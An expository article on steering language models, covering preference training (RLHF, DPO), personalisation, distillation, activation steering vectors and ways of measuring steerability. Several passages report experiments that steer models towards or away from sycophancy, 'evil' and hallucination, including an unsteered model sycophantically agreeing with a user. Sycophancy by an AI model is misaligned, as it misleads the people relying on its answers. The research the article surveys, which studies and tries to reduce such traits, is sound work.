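# Steering language models: what the term means, and how training on pooled preferences can be adapted to individuals

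## How language models are trained on pooled preferences and adjusted afterwards

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities. Steering a language model means moving its behaviour towards a chosen target, such as a tone, a goal, a political perspective or the wishes of one particular reader. Researchers roughly agree on this much, but they disagree about what else the term requires, for instance whether the change has to happen inside the model or whether an instruction in a chat window counts.

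Suppose a physician and a patient each ask a chatbot to explain the same line of a pathology report. Gârbacea (2026) uses a similar example in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* to argue that a helpful answer depends on who is asking. The physician may want the grading criteria and their bearing on treatment, while the patient wants to know what the words mean and how worried to be. Both answers can be accurate and well written, and neither is a worse version of the other. What does it mean to steer a model towards one of these readers, and how can a model trained on everybody's pooled choices serve that reader?

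### From comparisons to scores

Without further training, a language model only continues text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. They addressed this in three steps. First, they hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 (that is, continued its training) on answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each recording which of two texts a contractor preferred. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce the kind of response that contractors ranked highly. This procedure is called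 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used the core of it, with labellers who picked the best of four responses.

Rankings cover only the responses that somebody ranked, and the reward model extends them to new ones. It is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

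$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters in the formula, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose to set zero at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

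### Raising the reward while staying near the reference model

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives each response a probability. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

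averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty: the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

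This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, so this kind of training reweights responses the reference model could already produce.

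The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly the optimal policy reweights the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model gives only two explanations of the pathology line, one plain and one technical, and gives them equally often. If 62% of the comparisons favour the plain one, its reward is about 0.5 higher under Bradley–Terry. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the plain explanation 62% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99% of the time, and the physician almost never gets the technical one. Real training only approximates this optimum, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over too many possible responses to compute.

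Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this solution. DPO rearranges it to express the reward as $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss in terms of the policy's probabilities, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

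### Where the single user comes in

DPO simplifies the procedure but still assumes that everyone shares one reward function. The reward $r(x, y)$ depends on the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, but not on the person who chose. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) represent the raw data with a label $u$ on each comparison for the annotator who made it. They describe the standard practice as merging the annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar rule, dropping the label, and fitting a single $r(x, y)$. A personalised reward model would be $r(x, y, u)$, which also takes the person as an input.

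Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labelled by only one contractor because of cost, so there was usually no vote to take. The contractors' preferences were pooled when the model was fitted to their labels. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a model that gives each response a single score has to treat the remaining disagreement as noise, whether it arises because two people want different things or because one person is inconsistent.

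How much damage pooling does depends on how much people's preferences have in common, and there is some evidence that they have a good deal in common. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, fitted reward models on four groups at a time and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. This small drop is the best argument in the paper for pooling. But the labellers were contractors screened partly for agreement with the researchers. They worked from the same written instructions, and most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the result is weak evidence about physicians and patients, let alone users in general. Ouyang and colleagues write that it is impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and suggest models that developers could condition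 on the preferences of particular groups. Gârbacea says that pooled training serves an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well.

A pooled model can still infer something about who is asking from the prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *PRISM-X* about a model they trained with ordinary DPO on pooled ratings from PRISM, a dataset covering 1,500 people in 75 countries. Different people ask different things, so a model can learn which answers suit the people who tend to write a given sort of prompt. A physician who types in clinical shorthand may well get a clinical reply. But if two readers paste the identical line, with nothing else in the conversation, the model draws their replies from the same probability distribution. Kirk and colleagues also trained a personalised version, whose policy, $\pi(y \mid x, u)$, depends on the user, $u$, as well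 as the prompt.

### Four places to change behaviour after training

After preference training, a model can still be adjusted through its prompt, weights, activations or outputs. Kirk and colleagues observe that deployed systems typically personalise through the prompt, by inserting facts about the user into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Other methods change the weights, which are the numbers set by training. For example, the method in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses a second network to turn a user's text profile into a small set of personal weight changes in a single pass. Someone with access to the model's internals can also alter its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, by adding a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of those numbers. A developer can also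 choose among the model's outputs without changing its computation, for example by best-of-N sampling, which *Faster WIND* (2024) defines as drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward.

### A group, a persona or an individual

*Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field by how narrowly models are adapted: to the general public, to personas, or to single users whom the system recognises by an identifier. It defines a persona as a set of real users with shared traits. Elsewhere the word usually means an invented character. It is better to keep that meaning and call real people with a shared trait a group, since the two need different tests.

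Zhang and colleagues define a group's preferences strictly, as those that every member holds. Adding members can therefore shrink the list but never lengthen it, and adapting a model to "physicians" can't account for anything on which two physicians differ. A system told only that its reader is a physician can leave out the glossary, but it can't adjust for her twenty years of treating the disease or her dislike of bullet points.

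Developers tailor models to groups anyway, mostly because they lack data on individuals. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one user's interactions are often too few to learn from, so it helps to use data from people with similar preferences. Some of these groups are temporary. People who open a therapy chatbot may all want it to act like a therapist while they use it, but have few other preferences in common.

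A persona has no preferences beyond its description. If someone tells a model to answer as a blunt country doctor, or to write for an imaginary retired teacher of 58, anyone with the description can judge the result. A description of a real person may be wrong, and that person is the one who can say so. Personalisation in the strict sense means adapting a model to one identified person. To learn that person's preferences from choices, a developer needs user-linked data, meaning records that show which choices came from the same person.

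The difference between individual and group information is easy to miss in practice. One of the prompts that Kirk and colleagues tested lists a participant's age, gender, employment status and similar facts. Each participant gets a separate prompt, but it contains only group information, so two participants with the same entries would be treated the same. The study's other methods use what the person did, through either a written summary of past conversations and ratings or a set of learned numbers attached to that person's identifier.

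### Two senses of "distillation"

People sometimes describe adapting a pooled model to one person as "distilling" individual preferences out of aggregate ones. The loose and technical senses of the word imply different things about where the information comes from.

In its loose sense, "distil" means to derive something specific or compact from something larger. Kirk and colleagues use the word this way when they have GPT-4o condense a participant's demographics, stated preferences and rated conversations into a short profile. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) also uses it this way, for a short text that stands in for a user's history. In that paper, the right user's profile raised accuracy on a 15-way labelling task from 0.645 to about 0.75, while a random other user's profile of the same length reached only 0.665. But the language model that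 reads the profile does not change, and no component learns to imitate another.

The technical sense of distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which trained a small "student" network to match the output probabilities of a cumbersome "teacher". Those probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone, since they include the probability the teacher assigns to each alternative. A method counts as distillation in this sense if it trains a model to match the output of another model, or of the same model under better conditions.

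One such condition is a longer prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt $C$ as it does with it, by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the one in training and $X$ ordinary text. This differs from simply training on the prompt. Given the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt, a model expects 64 next; after fine-tuning on that list it has merely learned that such lists occur, and it doesn't open with 64. The prompt in the experiments held fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and on many evaluations the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. Contractors still preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the paper treats as weak evidence of a small loss.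 *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) later presented the technique as a general way for models to learn.

A developer can also distil a selection rule into the model. Best-of-N sampling generates N drafts for every answer and keeps the best. *BOND* (2024) trains the model to match the distribution of these winning drafts, so that it needs to generate only one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with a related method that still generates N drafts at the time of use but trains the model to supply good candidates, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the selection by itself.

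Some recent methods adapt models to individual users through what *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) calls on-policy self-distillation. One model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra information, and the student trains on its own outputs until it no longer needs that information. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), both receive the conversation so far and a running list of hypotheses about the user, and the teacher also receives the user's next message, including any feedback. In *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026), both receive the question and the user's profile, and the teacher also receives a rubric of what an answer for this user should address.

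By the same test, neither fitting a reward model nor DPO is distillation, since both train on human choices. In the two personal methods, the facts about the user enter through the inputs (the history, the profile, the next message and the rubric). A teacher model with only pooled training and no such input has no information specific to this patient for a student model to copy.

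## Steering defined by the part of the model that is changed

Researchers disagree about which changes to a model's prompt, weights, activations or outputs count as steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) uses the word only for changes to activations at inference time, while the model is generating text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) does the same. It notes that researchers sometimes also use "steering" for instruction following and prompt engineering, but it excludes both.

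Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM (2026) use the word much more broadly. *AI Steerability 360*, their paper describing an open-source toolkit, defines steering as "any lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior". By that definition, both a line in a system prompt and a new set of weights can steer a model.

Both camps group these methods into one family. Ostermann and colleagues call it "adaptation", which covers any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. The camps disagree about whether changing activations is different enough from the other methods to deserve its own name.

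### Four control surfaces

Miehling and colleagues sort steering methods by where they act on the model. They write the unsteered model as $p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $x$ is the prompt. The table shows their notation for four "control surfaces", with an example of how a developer might use each to make replies more formal.

| Surface | Notation | What changes | Making replies more formal |
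|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | A function $\sigma$ rewrites the prompt | Add an instruction to write formally |
| Structure | $p_{\theta'}(x)$ | New weights or a new architecture replace the old | Fine-tune on formal replies |
| State | $p_\theta^{h}(x)$ | "Hooks" $h$ alter activations or attention during the computation | Add a formality vector |
| Output | $d(p_\theta)(x)$ | A function $d$ alters how the text is drawn from the model | Draw several replies and keep the most formal |

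(The $\sigma$ here is unrelated to the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula.) State controls last only until the computation ends, while structural controls stay in the model until somebody removes them.

The narrow definition covers most, but not all, of the third row. The toolkit's state controls include PASTA, which rescales the model's attention scores so that chosen words in the prompt, such as an instruction, have more influence on the reply. This changes the internal computation during generation but adds no vector to the activations.

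### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

The standard example of steering in the narrow sense is contrastive activation addition (CAA). A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to that list, and CAA adds a further set of numbers.

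Suppose a developer wants more formal replies. The first step is to collect pairs of examples, each with one prompt $x_i$ and two replies to it, a formal one $y_i^+$ and a casual one $y_i^-$. The developer then runs both replies through the model and records the activations $a$ at one layer, by default at the last token in the IBM toolkit. The steering vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

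Suppose an activation had only two numbers. For a pair about a cancelled meeting, the formal reply gives (4, 1) and the casual one (1, 2), a difference of (3, −1). For a pair about a recipe, the replies give (6, 7) and (3, 6), a difference of (3, 1). The average difference is (3, 0). The first number is higher for the formal reply in both pairs, so averaging keeps that difference, while the differences in the second number have opposite signs and cancel. Averaging also keeps any other consistent difference between the replies. If every formal example is longer than its casual partner, the vector will push the model towards longer replies as well as more formal ones.

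Next, the developer chooses a layer and a strength $\alpha$, usually by trying several values. During generation, the program adds the scaled vector to the activations at that layer, for every token $t$ after the user's prompt:

$$\tilde{a}_t = a_t + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They built a vector from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and applied it to layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat with $\alpha = -10$. In the test prompt, an invented researcher gave her view on a question in her field and asked whether the model agreed. The unsteered model chose "Agree", while the steered model began by saying that it had no personal opinions and that there was no global consensus. One exchange isn't enough to tell whether the vector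 reduced sycophancy or just made the model reluctant to commit itself.

The effect of a strength of −10 also depends on how long the vector is and how it was made. Fan and colleagues compared mean-difference vectors with vectors taken from a linear classifier that separates positive from negative examples. On two of their three models, the classifier's vectors needed a strength about 20 times larger for a comparable effect.

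### The case for the narrow meaning

Ostermann and colleagues compare a model's possible behaviours to a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path across it. They expect steering to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space. Their argument requires only that approximately linear structure be common and stable enough in practice, not that the hypothesis hold for every concept or layer.

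They compare methods on eight functional criteria, because a separate mechanism would not matter much if it behaved like the others. The table below lists the criteria, with ratings for prompting and for steering with mean-difference vectors. "Mixed" means that the evidence conflicts, that there is little of it, or that results vary greatly by task.

| Criterion | Question | Prompting | Mean-difference steering |
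|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the behaviour stable across runs and small changes of input? | Mixed | Good |
| Generalisation | Does the change carry over to new settings? | Mixed | Mixed |
| Specificity | Does it leave unrelated behaviour alone? | Mixed | Good |
| Compute efficiency | Does it need little computation? | Good | Good |
| Data efficiency | Does it work with few examples? | Good | Good |
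| Composability | Do several changes work together? | Good | Mixed |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and check? | Good | Mixed |
| Reversibility | Can the developer easily undo it? | Good | Good |

Each method has five good ratings. Reversibility, which Ostermann and colleagues stress, separates steering from full fine-tuning but not from prompting, since anyone can delete a prompt. In this comparison, vectors differ from prompts in reliability and specificity. The supporting evidence includes earlier work in which interventions on activations raised or lowered sycophancy about as effectively as fine-tuning, while general knowledge scores stayed about the same. Ostermann and colleagues ran no experiments. They drew all the ratings from published results and call them "indicative rather than definitive".

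Another argument for the narrow meaning is that it is clearer. If a paper reports that steering failed on half its prompts, a reader who assumes the narrow meaning knows roughly what the researchers did. Under the broad meaning, the reader can't tell whether they changed the model or just wrote a bad instruction.

### The case for the broad meaning, and the trouble with "lightweight"

Most people who want a different answer care about the answer more than how the developer produced it. A patient who wants a plain explanation of a pathology report is served equally well whether the developer added an instruction or a vector to produce it. Ostermann and colleagues come close to this view when they define adaptation by its result and treat the mechanism as secondary.

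Developers also combine methods. Miehling and colleagues point out that a deployed model may have been trained with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, and then given a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, which makes it hard to tell which intervention produced a given output. Their toolkit gives all such methods one interface so that researchers can compare and combine them. In one experiment, they combined PASTA with DeAL, an output control that searches ahead for better continuations. They tested a small Qwen model on questions that check whether it repeats common falsehoods, and found that the combination could achieve better trade-offs between truthful and informative answers than either method alone. If "steering" meant only the PASTA half, we would need another word for what the whole pipeline does.

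The word "lightweight" is harder to defend. The toolkit's structural controls include fine-tuning, adapter layers (small trainable modules inserted into the model) and merging a model's weights with those of other models. Miehling and colleagues give supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation as an example of stacked steering operations. They set no limit on cost, data or time that would exclude the whole training of InstructGPT, so that seems to count as steering too.

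The amount of data a method needs doesn't reliably depend on which of the four surfaces it changes. Fan and colleagues made each of their vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative samples. Changing weights can take nearly as little data. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small set of extra weights, on the same 72 pairs per concept that they used for steering vectors.

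Some changes to activations require extensive preparation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built an 8-billion-parameter model in which human-understandable concepts correspond to directions that the model uses to produce its output, so strengthening or suppressing a concept is a simple edit. To make this possible, they assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model on over a trillion tokens.

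Permanence doesn't clearly separate steering from other changes to a model either. Suppose a developer adds the same $\alpha v$ at the same layer for every token of every conversation. Storing $\alpha v$ as a constant term among that layer's weights would turn this state control into a structural one, but the model would write exactly the same text. It seems more useful to report how much data and computation a change took, and how easily someone can undo it, than to decide whether it was light enough to be steering.

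### Prompting rewritten as a change to activations

The distinction between prompts and vectors is no sharper, because a prompt affects a reply only by changing the activations from which the model computes it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) base a method on this observation in *Steer Like the LLM*. Their usage falls between the two definitions, since they call it steering whenever someone elicits an attribute without changing the weights. This includes prompts and vectors but not fine-tuning.

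They start with a question $x$ and a version $x'$ of the same question with an added instruction, for example to be sycophantic. The model writes a reply $y'$ to the instructed version. They then run this reply through the model twice, once after $x'$ and once after $x$, and subtract the activations at each token $i$:

$$\Delta_i = a_i(x', y') - a_i(x, y')$$

Adding $\Delta_i$ to the uninstructed run reproduces the instructed activations exactly. This is true by construction for any prompt, so it shows only that prompts change activations. Whether $\Delta_i$ has a simple form is more informative. It would reduce to CAA's fixed $\alpha v$ if its direction and size were always the same. Heyman and Vandeputte find a constant direction plausible, but the size varies. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all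 at others.

They therefore let the strength depend on the token:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + \alpha\,\lambda(a_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(a) = \max(0,\; g \cdot a + b)$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $g$ and $b$ are trained numbers that set the steering strength at each token based on the activations. One version acts at a single layer and another at every layer. The main training scheme adjusts these numbers until the activations without the instruction match those with it, using replies that passed checks for coherence and the desired trait. This is distillation, with the prompted model as the teacher. Unlike context distillation, it stores the prompt's effect in a small add-on and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

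Heyman and Vandeputte tested three unwelcome traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) and compared methods at the point where replies were as coherent as prompted ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary mean-difference vector at one layer scored 34.8 for the trait, the token-dependent version at one layer scored 60.9, and the all-layer version scored 83.9, compared with 71.6 for the prompt. On two Llama models, the all-layer version and the prompt scored within about a point of each other. However, fixed-strength vectors did nearly as well when they were also trained to imitate the prompt and applied at every layer. They scored 83.6 on Qwen and beat the token-dependent version on the smaller Llama. Varying the strength by token clearly helped at a single layer, but when all layers were used, most of the benefit seems to have come from learning to imitate the prompt.

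Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. On Phi-3-mini, the prompt produced the requested format 72.5% of the time, and the all-layer imitation 48.8%. Training the add-on to make the right replies likely, without requiring its activations to match, raised the imitation's rate to 69.0%. For several kinds of instruction, the training barely reduced the mismatch in activations. A single vector also can't express every detail of some instructions. For example, a vector for writing several sections can't specify whether to write two or three. Adding a single-layer version to the prompt raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8%, though coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2.

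Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, approach the same border mathematically. They ask when changing a token that is already in the context can have the effect of adding a prompt token. The answer depends on attention, the step at which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For the token it is processing, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens available to it. Suppose the last token of a question has weight $w_n$ (before the weights are scaled to add up to 1) and contributes the vector $c_n$, while an added prompt token would have weight $w_p$ and contribute $c_p$. The changed last token can do the work of both if its new weight and vector are

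$$w' = w_n + w_p, \qquad c' = \frac{w_n c_n + w_p c_p}{w_n + w_p}$$

A single vector added to the last token's activations can match the effect of a prompt if some direction changes the token's weight without changing what it contributes. The proof covers attention at one layer and assumes the surrounding activations stay fixed. The same vector still matches the prompt for some later tokens but not others, and the match is harder to maintain with longer prompts. Zhu and Zhu state that they have not shown that prompting and adding a vector are equivalent for the whole model.

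If a prompt can guide a long reply from the beginning, a vector may not need to be added at every token. Zhu and Zhu added vectors only at the last token of the prompt, or for five tokens starting there, in four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On tasks such as controlling sentiment, politeness and the format of a mathematical answer, these brief interventions often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, and they did less damage to general ability. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering was better at getting the answer in plain text, possibly because the models tend to box answers and the instruction had to overcome that tendency.

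Prompts and vectors make overlapping changes to the same computation. They aren't interchangeable, because a prompt can include a number or a name, while a vector can be strengthened in small steps.

### How often steering vectors work

Fan and colleagues ran the largest of these reliability tests. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to taking on the persona of a caring peer. They used 50 prompts and many steering strengths, which produced 1.4 million replies in total. A judge model labelled a reply as under-steered if it lacked the concept, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful if it showed the concept in a coherent answer. Human annotators checked 600 of the labels and largely agreed with them.

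Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates appear to pool all the strengths, including many that were bound to be too weak or too strong, so they understate how often a well-tuned vector can succeed. Still, success was low at every strength. It rose and then fell as strength increased, and the best strength differed a good deal between concepts and somewhat between prompts. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest targets, with success rates of 7% to 15%.

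Some of this unreliability is a tuning problem. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations at the first few tokens. When they used it to choose which strengths to try, they found a working one about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text. But having to search for a new strength for each prompt removes some of the simplicity that makes vectors attractive.

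Success also depends on what the target behaviour requires. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering vectors with prompts for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering averaged 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the biographical knowledge that an imitation needs. Public figures came last for steering both in these averages and in the paper's account of how scores varied with steering strength, but the two rank some other categories differently, so the exact order is uncertain.

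Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between the positive and negative examples predicts a steering vector's success. They found almost no relation (a correlation of −0.045).

Results on one model may not carry over to another, either. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods other than CAA on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them. One of the methods, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late in the computation. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the first Llama model's accuracy from 26% to 32%. Of the ten models Da Silva and colleagues tried, two improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. Researchers also apply the narrow definition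 of steering loosely. Da Silva and colleagues introduce steering as a way of modifying activations, but DoLa reads the activations and changes only the final token probabilities, which would make it an output control in the IBM scheme.

### Side effects

A vector that produces the intended trait may also change other things, which Ostermann and colleagues list among the open problems of steering. A model stores many concepts in overlapping directions, so steering along one can also affect others. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies averaged about 80 and about 88. The averages for steered replies seem to include steering strengths well past the useful range, which would exaggerate the damage.

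Yang and colleagues compare methods more fairly by testing each one across its range of strengths. In October 2026 they reported tests of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the target concept was expressed, as well as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness, among other things. On both models, whenever an activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model, it also caused more side effects overall.

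This result applies to Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which Yang and colleagues retested. On an earlier benchmark, AxBench, the method's all-layer version had scored higher than prompting on both Gemma models, by 1.12 to 1.08 out of 2 on the larger one. AxBench measures only how well the reply expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it addresses the question. When Yang and colleagues included the wider set of side effects, the advantage became a trade-off. The table shows some of their figures for the smaller model on English prompts. Gains and losses are measured against the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

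| Method | Surface | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | Input | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | Structure | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| All-layer imitation of a prompt | State | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Mean-difference vector | State | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Yang and colleagues' overall result depends partly on their giving eleven side effects equal weight, and a developer who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently. The concepts also come from a list that Fan and colleagues rejected for their own study because many entries are very narrow, such as terms for multi-layer structures. Vectors may do better on broad traits like formality, as Bas and Novak's personality results suggest. Both models are also small by current standards. Still, this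 is the most thorough comparison of the group, and it weakens the claim that vectors are more specific than prompts.

At low strengths, some vectors slightly improved abilities they were not meant to affect, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are entangled, since the effect of a random disturbance would not depend on the vector's direction.

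In the table, the two state controls differ more from each other on concept, relevance and fluency than the all-layer imitation differs from LoRA, which changes weights. The part of a model that was changed is therefore a poor guide to how well the change worked or what else it disturbed. It is a better guide to who could have made the change, because adding a vector requires access to the model's internals, while a person using a commercial chatbot can change only the prompt.

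## Steerability defined by what can be measured in the output

Some researchers define steerability as how far, or how accurately, someone can change what a model writes. They leave out how the change is made and look at the text alone, because a person who can only type into a chat window can still tell whether the reply is closer to what they wanted.

Three groups have proposed formulas for measuring steerability from a model's output. The first measures how far the model moves from its usual behaviour, the second how close a person can get to something the model is able to produce, and the third how far the text lands from a requested point. These formulas can give completely different results for the same model.

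### Distance moved from the baseline

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures how far prompts alone can shift a model's behaviour. The paper comes from IBM and shares its first author with the later toolkit. It focuses on prompts mainly because they are simple and available to any user.

They begin with the model's evaluation profile, which describes how it behaves on a set of test prompts $X$. The model answers each prompt $x$ with a reply $y$, and a list of scoring functions $s$ rates the reply on several traits. The profile is the average distribution of those scores:

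$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(s(x, y)) \;\big|\; y \sim p_\theta(x),\; x \in X\,\big]$$

In the experiment, each score is the probability that a reply shows a trait such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. To steer the model, the researchers add $k$ statements to the system prompt, where $k$ is the steering budget, and tell the model that it abides by them as principles. One statement for conscientiousness is that it's important to do a thorough job. They then ask the model whether it would say a new statement, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks, and it answers yes or no. Some test statements express the trait and others its opposite, which helps to offset any general tendency to say yes.

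The answers give a curve over the range from 0 to 1, showing how likely the model is to answer in line with the trait. To compare two curves, Miehling and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one curve into the other. If each curve is a single point, this is just the distance between the points. There is one steerability index for each direction:

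$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p, \hat p^{+}) - W(p_k^{+}, \hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+}, \hat p^{-})}, \qquad \gamma_k^{-} = \frac{W(p, \hat p^{-}) - W(p_k^{-}, \hat p^{-})}{W(\hat p^{+}, \hat p^{-})}$$

Here $p$ is now the baseline profile for one trait, and $p_k^{+}$ and $p_k^{-}$ are the profiles after steering up and down with $k$ statements. The profiles with hats belong to a hypothetical model that gives every answer in the positive or the negative direction.

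Suppose each profile is a single point on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model scores 0.6 for agreeableness. If agreeable principles raise the score to 0.8, the distance to the top falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the upward index is 0.2. If disagreeable principles instead lower the score from 0.6 to 0.5, the distance to the bottom falls by 0.1, so the downward index is 0.1. An index is negative if the model moves the wrong way.

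Miehling and colleagues tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits, using statements from a dataset published by Anthropic. The models were generally easier to steer down than up. With a single statement, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards, Phi-3-mini 0.10 and 0.31, and Granite 7B 0.05 and 0.16. (The paper prints the downward figures with a minus sign, apparently to mark the direction.) More statements usually moved a model further, though Phi-3-medium sometimes moved back. The more capable models moved further and levelled off after fewer statements. All six were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the asymmetry may not hold for later models.

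Part of the asymmetry may come from how little room some models have left to move. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to that room, but the formula divides by the length of the whole scale, so a model with a baseline of 0.9 can't have an upward index above 0.1, even if one sentence moves it to the top. The baselines were often far from the middle, and Phi-3-mini's baseline on openness was almost at the end of the scale.

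The paper concludes that many current models have limited steerability. For single-point scores, though, the two indices add up to the distance between the steered-up and steered-down scores. By that rough estimate, one sentence moved Llama 3 8B across 78% of the scale, which doesn't seem very limited, and Granite 7B across 21%.

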